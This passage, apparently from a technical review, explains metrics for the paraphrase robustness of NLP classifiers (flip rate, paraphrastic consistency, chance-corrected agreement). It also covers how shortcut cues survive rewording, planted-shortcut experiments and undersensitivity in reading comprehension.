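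One of the researchers then read every paraphrase alongside its problem and decided whether it met the definition. Of a possible 9,000 or so (nine per problem), 7,782 remained, an average of 7.3 to 8.4 per problem depending on the dataset. To check these decisions, a second researcher and two outside annotators judged a sample of 100 paraphrases. Agreement among all four was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged whether each paraphrase was good enough to include, but did not independently solve the reworded problems to see if they arrived at the original label.

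The choice of problems also affects the scores. Srikanth and colleagues took half of their problems from those that a filtering algorithm had marked as easy and half from those it had marked as difficult. Within each half, they sampled evenly across a RoBERTa model's confidence in the correct answer. ParaNLU therefore contains far more borderline problems than the datasets it came from. To estimate consistency on an ordinary test set, they weight the problems to restore the original mix of confidence levels. This raises RoBERTa's consistency score on the abductive problems from 0.70 to 0.86, so readers need to know whether a published figure is weighted.

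### The flip rate

With one paraphrase for each original, the simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (paraphrased examples on which the prediction changed) / (all paraphrased examples).

Verma and colleagues chose the flip rate over the change in accuracy, which can hide most of the changes in a model's predictions. If a model changes 60 correct predictions in PaRTE to incorrect ones and 60 incorrect predictions to correct ones, its accuracy stays the same, but its flip rate is 120/1,126, or 10.7 percent. Verma and colleagues also argue that a robust model should keep its prediction even if that prediction was wrong.

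Faghih and colleagues found an almost perfect case of this cancellation. They graded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B answered 16.9 percent of the original questions correctly, and "correct" was also its most common result across the rewordings for 16.9 percent of the questions. Yet the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the rewordings for 23.1 percent of the questions. By their figures, about half of these differences were switches between an incorrect answer and no answer, which do not affect accuracy.

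Some researchers report separate flip rates for answers that were originally right and originally wrong. The two rates are shares of different groups, so the higher rate can represent fewer problems. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's usual result across the rewordings was wrong for 1.9 percent of the problems it had first solved and right for 22.4 percent of those it had first failed. Because the model had solved 94 percent of the originals, slightly more problems went from right to wrong (1.8 percent of the total) than from wrong to right (1.3 percent).

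The flip rate uses the original wording as the reference point. That makes sense for a test set with one paraphrase per example, but the original is only one of the sentences its writer could have written.

### Paraphrastic consistency

Srikanth and colleagues measure paraphrastic consistency (P_C), the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. They treat all wordings of a problem alike.

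Let θ be the model's accuracy within one paraphrase set, meaning the share of the wordings of that problem that it gets right. If a tester draws two wordings at random, the model gets both right with probability θ × θ, and both wrong with probability (1 − θ) × (1 − θ). Writing E for the average over all problems,

P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²].

Since (1 − θ)² = 1 − 2θ + θ², the two terms add up to 1 − 2θ + 2θ² for each problem, which is 1 − 2θ(1 − θ). Hence

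P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

The product θ(1 − θ) is the probability that the model gets the first wording right and the second wrong. The factor of 2 accounts for the opposite order, which is equally likely. The product is zero if the model gets all the wordings of a problem right or all of them wrong, and largest if it gets half of them right.

It is also the variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. This allows Srikanth and colleagues to divide up the variance in the model's results. If A is the model's accuracy over all wordings of all problems, then

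A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The total variance, A(1 − A), is the sum of E[θ(1 − θ)], which comes from differences in wording within a problem, and Var(θ), which comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Dividing E[θ(1 − θ)] by A(1 − A) gives the share of the variance that is due to wording.

Var(θ) cannot be negative, so E[θ(1 − θ)] can be at most A(1 − A). This puts a floor under the measure:

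P_C ≥ 1 − 2A(1 − A).

The table shows three models that are each right 80 percent of the time, on problems with five wordings each.

| Correct answers per problem | P_C | Share of variance due to wording | Agreement over distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 on four-fifths of the problems, 0 of 5 on the rest | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 of 5, in equal proportions | 0.87 | 40% | 0.84 |
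| 4 of 5 on every problem | 0.68 | 100% | 0.60 |

The model in the top row solves a problem either in every wording or in none. The model in the bottom row solves every problem in most wordings, so all of its errors depend on the phrasing. Its P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the lowest possible at this accuracy. An ordinary test set with one wording per problem would give all three models the same expected score.

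The lowest possible P_C rises as accuracy moves away from 50 percent, so comparing P_C between models of different accuracy is risky. At 95 percent accuracy, the minimum is 0.905, and a model with that score depends on wording as much as its accuracy allows. In a model with 50 percent accuracy and the same P_C, wording would account for only 19 percent of the variance in its results.

### Why small sets inflate the score

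The last column of the table is lower than P_C because the formula for P_C allows the same wording to be drawn twice, and a wording always agrees with itself. With five wordings, 5 of the 25 possible ordered pairs consist of the same wording twice.

Suppose the tester counts only distinct pairs. Five wordings form ten such pairs. If the model gets four wordings right, six pairs consist of two correct answers and four pairs are mixed, so the agreement is 6/10 = 0.60 instead of 0.68. In general, for a set of n wordings,

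score with repeats = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × score over distinct pairs.

A score of 0.90 over distinct pairs becomes 0.95 with two wordings per problem, but only 0.91 with eight, which is about as many as ParaNLU has.

The result of 0.60 can be below the floor of 0.68 because the floor applies when θ is the model's accuracy over all the wordings that someone might have written, and five wordings are only a sample of these. Accuracy in a sample varies randomly around the true value. If a tester puts the sample accuracies straight into the formula, this variation counts as a difference between problems, which makes wording look less important than it is. Counting distinct pairs removes the bias, so it is the better choice for small sets.

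In a 2021 study, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues gave models different wordings of a sentence with a blank, such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...", and let them choose from a list of possible answers. A set of n wordings contains n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. The consistency score is the percentage of those pairs for which the model chose the same answer both times, whether or not it was correct.

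*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which presents a method for training models to withstand changes in the prompt, uses the same calculation for labels. If a model sees V versions of an input and gives label c to n_c of them, the agreement is

Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (V(V − 1)),

with the sum running over the labels. For four answers of one kind and one of another, this is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.60, as before.

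### When there are more than two labels

P_C uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. With two labels, that is enough to tell whether two answers match, because two wrong answers to the same problem must be identical, but with three or more labels, wrong answers may differ. If the correct label for an NLI example is neutral, and a model chooses entailment for one wording and contradiction for another, P_C counts the pair as consistent. The flip rate and the pairwise measure that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues use would both count it as inconsistent.

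The tasks in ParaNLU have two labels, so its scores do not have this problem. But Srikanth and colleagues suggest that their approach can extend to any task with right-or-wrong scoring, and there it can hide a lot. Faghih and colleagues computed the probability that two randomly drawn wordings produce different results, which is

1 − Σ p_l²,

where p_l is the share of wordings with result l. If the only results are right and wrong, this is simply one minus the consistency within the set. For LLaMA-3 8B on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, it was 0.11 when they distinguished only right from wrong. When they treated every different number as a different result, it was 0.45. The model solved just 30 percent of the original problems, and most of its inconsistency lay in giving one wrong number for one wording and another wrong number for the next.

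### Sensitivity and consistency under reworded instructions

Errica and colleagues use two measures that behave differently from P_C. Both start from the shares of the reworded instructions under which the model gives a text each label. Call the share for label c and text x p(c|x), and let C be the number of labels. The sensitivity of the model on that text is

S(x) = −Σ p(c|x) ln p(c|x) / ln C.

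The numerator is the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are. Dividing by ln C makes sensitivity range from 0, when the model always gives the same label, to 1, when it gives all labels equally often. If the model gives one label under 24 of 30 instructions and another label under the remaining 6, the entropy is 0.50. Sensitivity is then 0.72 in a task with two labels but 0.46 in a task with three, so it is hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of labels.

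A developer can compute sensitivity without knowing any correct labels. What Errica and colleagues call consistency does require them, because it compares different texts that have the same correct label. For two such texts, x and x′,

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c|x) − p(c|x′)|.

The consistency between two texts is one minus the total variation distance between their label shares. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Suppose the three labels receive shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for one text, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for another. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.3 and the consistency is 0.7. The score for a class is the average consistency over all pairs of texts in it.

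Consistency measures whether a model treats the members of a class alike. Despite its name, it does not measure whether the model gives the same answer to different wordings of one text. Low consistency can mean that the instruction works for some kinds of text and fails for others, which is useful to a developer repairing a prompt. Errica and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random has both a sensitivity and a consistency near 1, because its guesses are spread in the same way for every text.

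### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that ignores its input and always chooses the same label gets a perfect score on every stability measure described so far. The table compares it with random guessing on a task with two equally common labels. The values for random guessing assume many wordings, except in the last row, which assumes five.

| Measure | One constant label | Random guessing |
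|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0 | 0.5 |
| P_C | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise agreement on the label | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency within a class (Errica and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of problems with every wording correct | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The constant classifier has a P_C of 1 because all the wordings in a paraphrase set have the same correct label. It is therefore right on every wording of half the problems and wrong on every wording of the rest.

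Elazar, Kassner and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate. BERT-large was about twice as accurate, at 48.1 percent, but only 61.1 percent consistent.

Trained models can also be highly consistent but inaccurate. When Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5 percent or less of the available training data, the model gave the same answer to every example, which made it highly consistent but only about 50 percent accurate. In experiments by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 7B declined to answer about 97 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. On average, 98.2 percent of a question's wordings led to the same result, but the model answered only 0.4 percent of the original questions correctly.

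The usual remedy is to report accuracy next to consistency, or to combine them. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues also count the cases in which a model answers every wording correctly (last row of the table). BERT-large scored 29.5 percent on this measure, against 23.1 percent for the constant baseline. The measure becomes stricter as the sets grow. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of getting each wording right would get every wording right in 90 percent of sets of two, but in only 66 percent of sets of eight.

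### Correcting for chance

Another remedy is to subtract the agreement that a classifier would reach by chance. Cohen's kappa, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses to evaluate language models as judges, does this for two sets of labels:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each label kept its overall frequency. In a paraphrase test, the two sets are the predictions on the originals and those on the paraphrases.

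Suppose a spam filter labels 90 of 100 messages "not spam", both before and after rewording, and gives the same label both times to 90 messages. Unrelated predictions with these frequencies would agree on "not spam" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and on "spam" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.44.

The counts show why kappa is so much lower than 0.90. The filter must have labeled 85 messages "not spam" both before and after paraphrasing, labeled 5 "spam" both times, and switched 5 in each direction. It therefore changed its label on half of the 10 messages it originally labeled "spam". If it had used both labels equally often, 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

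*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a real example, although it compares models instead of wordings. Three language models annotated the same material, and in one category they agreed most of the time because all of them nearly always answered "False". Their kappa values were low because they did not agree on which items should receive the rarer label.

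A simpler correction uses a chance level that depends only on the format of the test. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses this correction to compare tests with different numbers of options, and sets the chance level at one half for yes-or-no judgments. This puts the tests on a common scale, but the spam filter would score (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80, because the correction ignores how often the filter predicts "not spam".

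Kappa can drop sharply after a few changed answers when one label is much more common than the other. This affects even an excellent spam filter, because if 90 percent of messages are harmless, it will label most messages "not spam". *Flip-Flop Consistency* omits a related version of kappa because of this problem and reports raw agreement alongside a measure of task performance. A tester can also report the flip rate separately for each original prediction, which in the example is 5 out of 90 for "not spam" and 5 out of 10 for "spam".

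It also matters what the tester applies kappa to. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether answers were right or wrong, in order to find out if people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both are right or both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

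For two wordings on which a model has the same accuracy A, the agreement expected by chance is A² + (1 − A)², or 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is also the floor of P_C. The corrected score then equals one minus the share of variance due to wording. For the model in the middle row of the 80 percent table, the score is (0.872 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.60, so wording accounts for 40 percent of the variance. The variance share that Srikanth and colleagues report is therefore already a form of chance correction.

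However, this version does not detect the constant classifier. On a balanced task with two labels, that classifier has an accuracy of 0.5 and a P_C of 1, so its corrected score is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Kappa computed on the predicted labels does detect it, because expected and observed agreement are both 1, which makes kappa undefined (0/0).

Neither version of kappa detects a classifier's reliance on a shortcut word if the paraphrases keep that word. Suppose half the reviews in a test contain "awful", all of their paraphrases do too, and no other review or paraphrase does. A classifier that labels reviews only by whether they contain "awful" then predicts each label half the time and gives every paraphrase the same label as its original, so its kappa on predicted labels is 1. Its kappa on correctness is also 1, as long as it gets some reviews right and some wrong. Both calculations use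 only the classifier's answers and the correct labels, so they cannot show whether any paraphrase removed the word.

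## Which rewordings leave a shortcut intact

A classifier that depends on one word changes its answer only when a paraphrase removes that word. Its score on a paraphrase test therefore depends on cue retention, the probability that a paraphrase still contains the feature the shortcut relies on. Cue retention ranges from low to nearly 1 across features, and for any given feature it can also depend on the kind of rewording.

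### The arithmetic of a one-word rule

Take again the rule that labels a review negative if it contains "awful" and positive otherwise. Suppose the original review contains the word, and each paraphrase keeps it with probability q, independently of the others. The rule's expected flip rate is then 1 − q, the probability that a paraphrase drops the word.

Two paraphrases of the review receive the same label if both keep the word or both lose it, so

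agreement between two paraphrases = q² + (1 − q)².

If q is 0.95, the flip rate is 5 percent and the agreement is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. If q is 0.8, the flip rate is 20 percent and the agreement is 0.68. Both values of q are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often paraphrasers keep "awful".

For a single review, this agreement equals paraphrastic consistency (P_C). The rule is right on a share q of the wordings when the correct label is negative, and on a share 1 − q when it is positive, as with "The plot was far from awful". The formula gives the same result in both cases, so the rule looks as consistent on reviews it usually gets wrong as on reviews it usually gets right.

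In practice, paraphrases of some reviews probably keep the word more often than paraphrases of others. In an extreme case, paraphrases always keep "awful" for four-fifths of the reviews and always lose it for the rest. The flip rate is still 20 percent, but all paraphrases of the same review get the same label. A tester who compared the paraphrases only with each other, and never with the original, would find no inconsistency.

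Most reviews do not contain "awful" in the first place. If a share s of the originals contain it, and a paraphrase of any other review introduces it with probability r, the flip rate over the whole test is

s(1 − q) + (1 − s)r.

With s = 0.25, q = 0.8 and r = 0.01, the one-word rule's flip rate is 0.05 + 0.0075, or just under 6 percent. The models that Verma and colleagues tested on PaRTE, a different task, changed 8 to 16 percent of their predictions, so a one-word rule can have a lower flip rate than a fine-tuned neural network.

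### Synonyms, combinations and topics

A shortcut can also use a family of synonyms, such as "awful", "dreadful" and "terrible". A paraphrase that drops "awful" may substitute another member of the family. If that happens with probability c, retention rises from q to q + (1 − q)c. With q = 0.8 and c = 0.75, retention is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. The broader rule would still misclassify "far from dreadful", but its flip rate is a quarter of the original rule's.

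A classifier may also depend on a group of words, which need not be adjacent. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier methods for examining influential words one at a time rather than in such groups. A group's effect on retention depends on whether the classifier needs all of the words or any one of them. In the table, each word survives with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

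| What the rule responds to | Retention | Flip rate | Agreement between two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words that must both be present | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| One word | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| One word or any of its synonyms (c = 0.75) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| Any of three words, all in the original | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| The topic of the text | close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

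Long reviews usually contain several opinion words, so a classifier that merely counts them may hardly ever change its answer.

The last row follows from the definition of a paraphrase. A classifier might label every review of a horror film as negative. A label-preserving paraphrase has to keep the situation the original describes, so it will still be about a horror film. A careful reviewer would reject a paraphrase that changed the topic. Checking paraphrases for faithfulness therefore makes the test less likely to expose this kind of shortcut.

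### Planted shortcuts of several kinds

Experimenters can study these differences by planting shortcuts themselves. In addition to the single word "honestly", Zhou and colleagues planted four other kinds of cue in Yelp reviews and in short texts labeled with one of four emotions:

- **Synonyms:** one of 15 phrases such as "honestly", "frankly speaking" and "to tell the truth".
- **Category:** an opening sentence, "I wrote this review in ...", completed with a country or a city.
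- **Register:** a formal or a casual version of the text, which a language model wrote.
- **Author:** a version in the style of Shakespeare or of Hemingway.

As with "honestly", each cue was more common in texts with higher ratings, or in excited texts than in neutral ones, and one of the two test sets reversed this link. For the last three kinds, texts without the cue received the alternative, such as a city instead of a country. A classifier that ignored the cue would do equally well on both test sets. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

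| Planted cue | Yelp, same link | Yelp, reversed | Emotions, same link | Emotions, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | 63.4 | 36.4 | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| Synonyms | 63.5 | 44.8 | 91.0 | 50.2 |
| Category | 65.0 | 38.1 | 91.5 | 33.7 |
| Register | 60.8 | 41.5 | 89.1 | 30.2 |
| Author | 60.4 | 33.3 | 73.7 | 18.7 |

BERT could have produced the synonym result by learning each phrase separately, without a general idea of frankness, because the same 15 phrases occurred in training and testing. The category result is better evidence of a broad cue, because none of the countries and cities in the test texts had appeared in training. BERT must therefore have been able to distinguish countries from cities in general.

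Zhou and colleagues also made topic a shortcut. They added a comment on either aroma or appearance to reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth, with aroma comments more common at higher ratings. Reversing this link reduced BERT's accuracy from 78.8 to 66.4 percent. In another version, they added aroma comments that were as favorable as the rest of the review. When they broke that match in the test set, accuracy fell from 91.2 to 69.5 percent.

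They did not run a paraphrase test, but paraphrasing would affect the cues differently. A paraphraser can drop "honestly" without changing the meaning much. The country and the aroma comment are part of what the text reports, so a faithful paraphrase keeps them. A formal and a casual version of the same review are rough paraphrases of each other, so a paraphrase may or may not change the register. A test would expose BERT's dependence on register only if its paraphrases changed the register.

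Even a paraphrase that removes the cue may lower accuracy only slightly. After training with "honestly" as the cue, BERT still scored 88.8 percent on the original emotion texts, without the inserted word. Removing the cue lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, while reversing it lowered accuracy by 71. Macro F1, which weights every label equally, fell more than accuracy when the cue was absent, from 0.83 to 0.71, so performance probably fell most on the rarer emotions.

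These planted links were unusually strong. When Zhou and colleagues inserted "honestly" into the training texts at 80 percent of the original rates, the gap between the two emotion tests shrank from 71 points to 31, and at 60 percent it shrank to 5.5. The gap for author style shrank less, from 55 points to 36 and then 19.

### Larger models and later experiments

The three Llama models in the same experiments had different weaknesses from BERT. On the emotion texts, reversing the link with countries and cities lowered each model's accuracy by two points or less, compared with 58 for BERT. But they were highly sensitive to style. When the link with register was reversed, accuracy fell from 86.9 to 39.2 percent for Llama 2 13B and from 88.4 to 45.2 percent for Llama 3 8B. With the synonym cue, the newer Llama 3 8B lost 27 points and Llama 2 13B lost less than 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest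 that better pretraining may help a model detect subtle features, including ones it should ignore.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) later tested a cue that most faithful paraphrases would keep, an actor's name. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3 percent of the training reviews, they inserted one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. When the test reviews kept their original names, the model correctly classified 84.1 percent of positive reviews and 69.9 percent of negative ones. When the reviews instead contained the name associated with the opposite label, those figures fell to 54.3 and 33.4 percent.

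When an actor's name was planted in 1 percent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of this effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. These heads pushed the prediction toward a label in response to the name itself, so any paraphrase that still named the actor would leave that influence in place.

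Cues that survive paraphrase also occur in untampered data. Ravuru and Srivastava searched CivilComments, a dataset of comments labeled as toxic or not, and selected ten surface patterns that correlated with a label. Six of them contained words for demographic identities. Editing out the patterns shifted the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa in all ten cases, but the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of each one is uncertain.

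BERT classified 92.6 percent of the comments correctly overall, but only 59.0 percent in the worst combination of identity and label. A faithful paraphrase of a comment about a religious group still mentions that group, so a paraphrase test would be unlikely to detect a classifier's reliance on the mention.

### When the cue is the grammar

Some cues are sentence structures instead of words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia. The models completed facts instead of choosing labels, but the same principle applies. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. One training sentence about countries followed the form "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The wording was deliberately vague,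 so the model could learn to recognize a question about countries by its grammar.

Shaib and colleagues then changed the sentences in several ways and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. The examples in the table come from their simpler illustration, in which the answer is "France".

| Change | Example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
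| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| New sentence structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The smallest model, with about a billion parameters, was almost unaffected by synonyms but lost 40 percentage points when the sentence structure changed. Synonyms preserve the order of the parts of speech, so a cue that depends on that order survives, but restructuring destroys it even if the meaning stays the same. The high score with antonyms suggests that the model relied little on the replaced words.

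The "awful" rule has the opposite weakness. It still applies when the sentence is restructured, as in "What was awful was the plot", but not when a synonym replaces the word, as in "The plot was dreadful".

| Cue | Synonyms replace the main words | The sentence structure changes |
|---|---|---|
| The word "awful" | usually lost | usually kept |
| A grammatical pattern | kept | usually lost |
| The topic | kept | kept |

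A tester who only swapped synonyms would therefore conclude that OLMo-2 1B was very robust, and one who rearranged sentences would conclude the same about the "awful" rule.

When Shaib and colleagues put facts into the sentence pattern of another kind of fact, accuracy fell to 0.42 for the smallest OLMo-2 model and 0.40 for the largest. This drop is evidence against the alternative explanation that the models had simply memorized which names go together, because models that had memorized the pairs should still have answered correctly.

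The models probably relied on a mixture of grammar and familiar wording, since they mostly failed on nonsense sentences that had the right grammatical pattern. The experiment also encouraged this, because there were about two training examples for each subject, and with such vague wording, the pattern may often have been the only clue to the answer.

Shaib and colleagues found a similar difference when they reworded the instructions for two classification tasks on which OLMo-2 7B had been trained. On tweets labeled by sentiment, the model scored 0.85 with synonyms in the instruction and 0.59 with a restructured instruction. On an NLI dataset, it scored 0.61 and 0.48. These figures cover only examples the model had answered correctly with the original instruction. On the tweets, GPT-4o scored higher with restructuring (0.75) than with synonyms (0.69), but the researchers could not confirm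 that it had been trained on the same data.

### Deleting words from current models' inputs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, provide more recent evidence that stability depends on which cues an edit leaves in place. They deleted whole classes of words from NLI examples and tested eight large language models on the resulting texts. Deleting words is much cruder than paraphrasing, since people find many of these texts hard or impossible to label, but it lets them control which cues remain.

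To compare models of different accuracy, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

share retained = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

Fine-tuned RoBERTa was right on 87.8 percent of MultiNLI examples, where chance is 33.3 percent. Without the nouns, it kept 72 percent of its advantage over chance, for an accuracy of about 73 percent. The seven language models that answered directly kept 36 to 70 percent of theirs on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer simple cues. The eighth, Grok 4.7, reasoned before answering and kept similar shares on both (43 and 38 percent), but it was tested on only 400 examples per task.

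MultiNLI is old and widely available, so the models might have seen its examples in training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new examples from recent Wikipedia text. They had language models write 168 in the style of MultiNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, and kept only examples whose labels human volunteers had confirmed. With nouns deleted, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. Deleting function words, which include "not", reversed this advantage.

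Deleting nouns leaves "not" in the sentence, so a model that relies on negation can answer as before and look robust. The same model looks fragile when "not" is deleted.

### Human and automatic paraphrases

The choice of paraphraser also affects whether a cue survives, because some paraphrasers change more of the text than others. In *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), two different types of language model, LLaDA and LLaMA, rephrased the same texts. LLaDA kept noticeably more of the original wording on two standard measures of word overlap, so a word-based shortcut would probably look more stable on its paraphrases.

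Rewriting can also affect stylistic cues. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tests whether language models make texts more uniform in linguistic complexity while keeping their meaning similar. Where they do, a classifier that relies on complexity would lose its cue.

Srikanth and colleagues directly compared paraphrases written by people with paraphrases generated by programs. For the problems in ParaNLU, they generated paraphrases with GPT-3 and with a program that lets the user control how far the wording departs from the original. After they checked the results by the same criteria as the human paraphrases, 7,295 reworded problems remained. The programs were given only the sentence to be reworded, whereas the human writers saw the whole problem.

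RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases for three of the four datasets, all except Social, a set of defeasible problems about social norms. The table shows how far each kind of paraphrase departed from the original sentences. Lexical distance is based on the characters that differ between the words of the original and those of the paraphrase, and syntactic distance is based on differences in sentence structure.

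| Dataset | Lexical distance, automatic / human | Syntactic distance, automatic / human | Similarity of meaning, automatic / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 25.0 / 35.3 | 20.3 / 26.8 | 74.3 / 64.0 |
| Defeasible, SNLI | 24.1 / 34.4 | 18.5 / 24.6 | 76.3 / 67.4 |
| Defeasible, ATOMIC | 30.4 / 36.9 | 19.2 / 22.4 | 66.7 / 58.7 |
| Defeasible, Social | 30.8 / 40.0 | 22.2 / 24.5 | 70.1 / 60.1 |

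People changed both the words and the structure more than the programs did, so their paraphrases probably removed more cues. This would explain why RoBERTa's answers changed more often on the human paraphrases.

But the comparison does not prove that cue retention was responsible. The distances measure changes anywhere in the sentence, so they do not show whether a particular cue survived. The human paraphrases also changed the meaning more, so some may have been harder problems. And the lexical gap between human and automatic paraphrases was larger on the Social dataset than on ATOMIC (9.2 points against 6.5), yet RoBERTa was not more consistent on the automatic paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that this is because the Social problems have no premise, which gives people less context for rewording them.

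Another experiment by Srikanth and colleagues comes closer to measuring cue retention. They trained a partial-input model on the defeasible problems, giving it only the new piece of information. They selected the problems whose original wording it classified correctly, since these were the most likely to contain an annotation artifact. The model correctly classified 77 to 82 percent of the human paraphrases of these problems, depending on the dataset. When they reweighted the results to restore the usual mix of problems, accuracy was only 54 to 59 percent, and they concluded that most of the artifacts had not survived.

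These percentages overstate how often the paraphrases kept the cue, because a model that has lost its cue can still guess correctly. Let q be the share of paraphrases that kept the cue. If the model is always right when the cue remains and otherwise guesses between the two labels with equal probability, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2, so q is twice the accuracy minus one. This rough calculation puts q at 54 to 64 percent for the unweighted figures and only 8 to 18 percent for the reweighted ones.

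The conclusion that most artifacts disappeared depends heavily on the weighting. Selecting problems that the model answered correctly in their original wording also lowers the estimates, because some of those correct answers were probably lucky. The experiment doesn't show whether people removed most of the cues or only some.

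## Keeping the same answer when the meaning has changed

A classifier is oversensitive when it changes its prediction after an edit that preserves the meaning relevant to the label, and undersensitive when it keeps its prediction after an edit that changes that meaning enough to require a different label. The table shows both errors for the one-word "awful" rule, starting from the review "The plot was awful".

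| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Label-relevant meaning stays the same | correct: "Awful plot" | oversensitivity: "The plot was dreadful" |
| Label-relevant meaning changes | undersensitivity: "The plot was far from awful" | correct: "The plot was superb" |

A paraphrase test includes only rewordings that preserve the label, because its builders discard the rest. A low flip rate therefore puts no limit on how often a classifier wrongly keeps its answer when an edit changes the label. For example, a classifier that calls every review negative has a flip rate of zero, but it also gives the same answer after every edit that changes the label.

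The "awful" rule can also do well in one row and badly in the other. An editor can make the review positive by replacing "awful", which the rule handles correctly, or by adding "far from" before it, which the rule gets wrong. Suppose that paraphrases keep "awful" 95 percent of the time and label-changing edits keep it 40 percent of the time. The rule is wrong on paraphrases that drop the word and on label-changing edits that keep it, so its error rate is 5 percent in the top row and 40 percent in the bottom row.

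Some changes of meaning leave the correct label the same. If the complaint in a negative review is changed to "The acting was awful", the review is still negative. So to measure undersensitivity, a tester has to know the correct label of each edited text.

### Searching for unanswerable questions

The most detailed study of undersensitivity concerns reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT Large on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so the model can also reply that there is none.

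When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98 percent confidence. Welbl and colleagues then replaced relevant information in the question with irrelevant content, so that the passage no longer answered it. BERT still gave the same answer, with 99 percent confidence.

An automatic search found such questions by replacing words in one of two ways. It either swapped a name for another of the same type, turning "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" into a question about monks in Las Vegas, or swapped a word for another of the same part of speech, such as "betrayed" for "patronized". In each round, it tried a random sample of replacements and kept the five altered questions for which the model gave the original answer the highest probability. It stopped when the model gave that answer a higher probability for an altered question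 than for the original question.

With part-of-speech swaps, a search of one round and 32 replacements succeeded for more than 60 percent of the questions, and a larger search succeeded for up to 95 percent. With names, a search of up to six rounds and 256 replacements per round succeeded for 55 percent.

However, many of the altered questions were faulty. Welbl and colleagues inspected samples of 100 successful alterations and judged 84 percent of the name swaps valid, but only 51 percent of the part-of-speech swaps. Of the remaining part-of-speech swaps, 24 percentage points made no sense (such as "Who built the monks?"), 15 still had the original answer, and 10 were ungrammatical. Multiplying the success rates by the valid shares gives valid success rates of about 48 percent for part-of-speech swaps and 46 percent for name swaps. These figures are rough because the program stopped at its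 first success and might have found a valid question later.

They are also worst-case figures, because the larger search could try up to 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 versions of a question and succeeded if any one of them worked. When Welbl and colleagues instead searched a large collection of existing questions, they rarely found one that left the answer unchanged.

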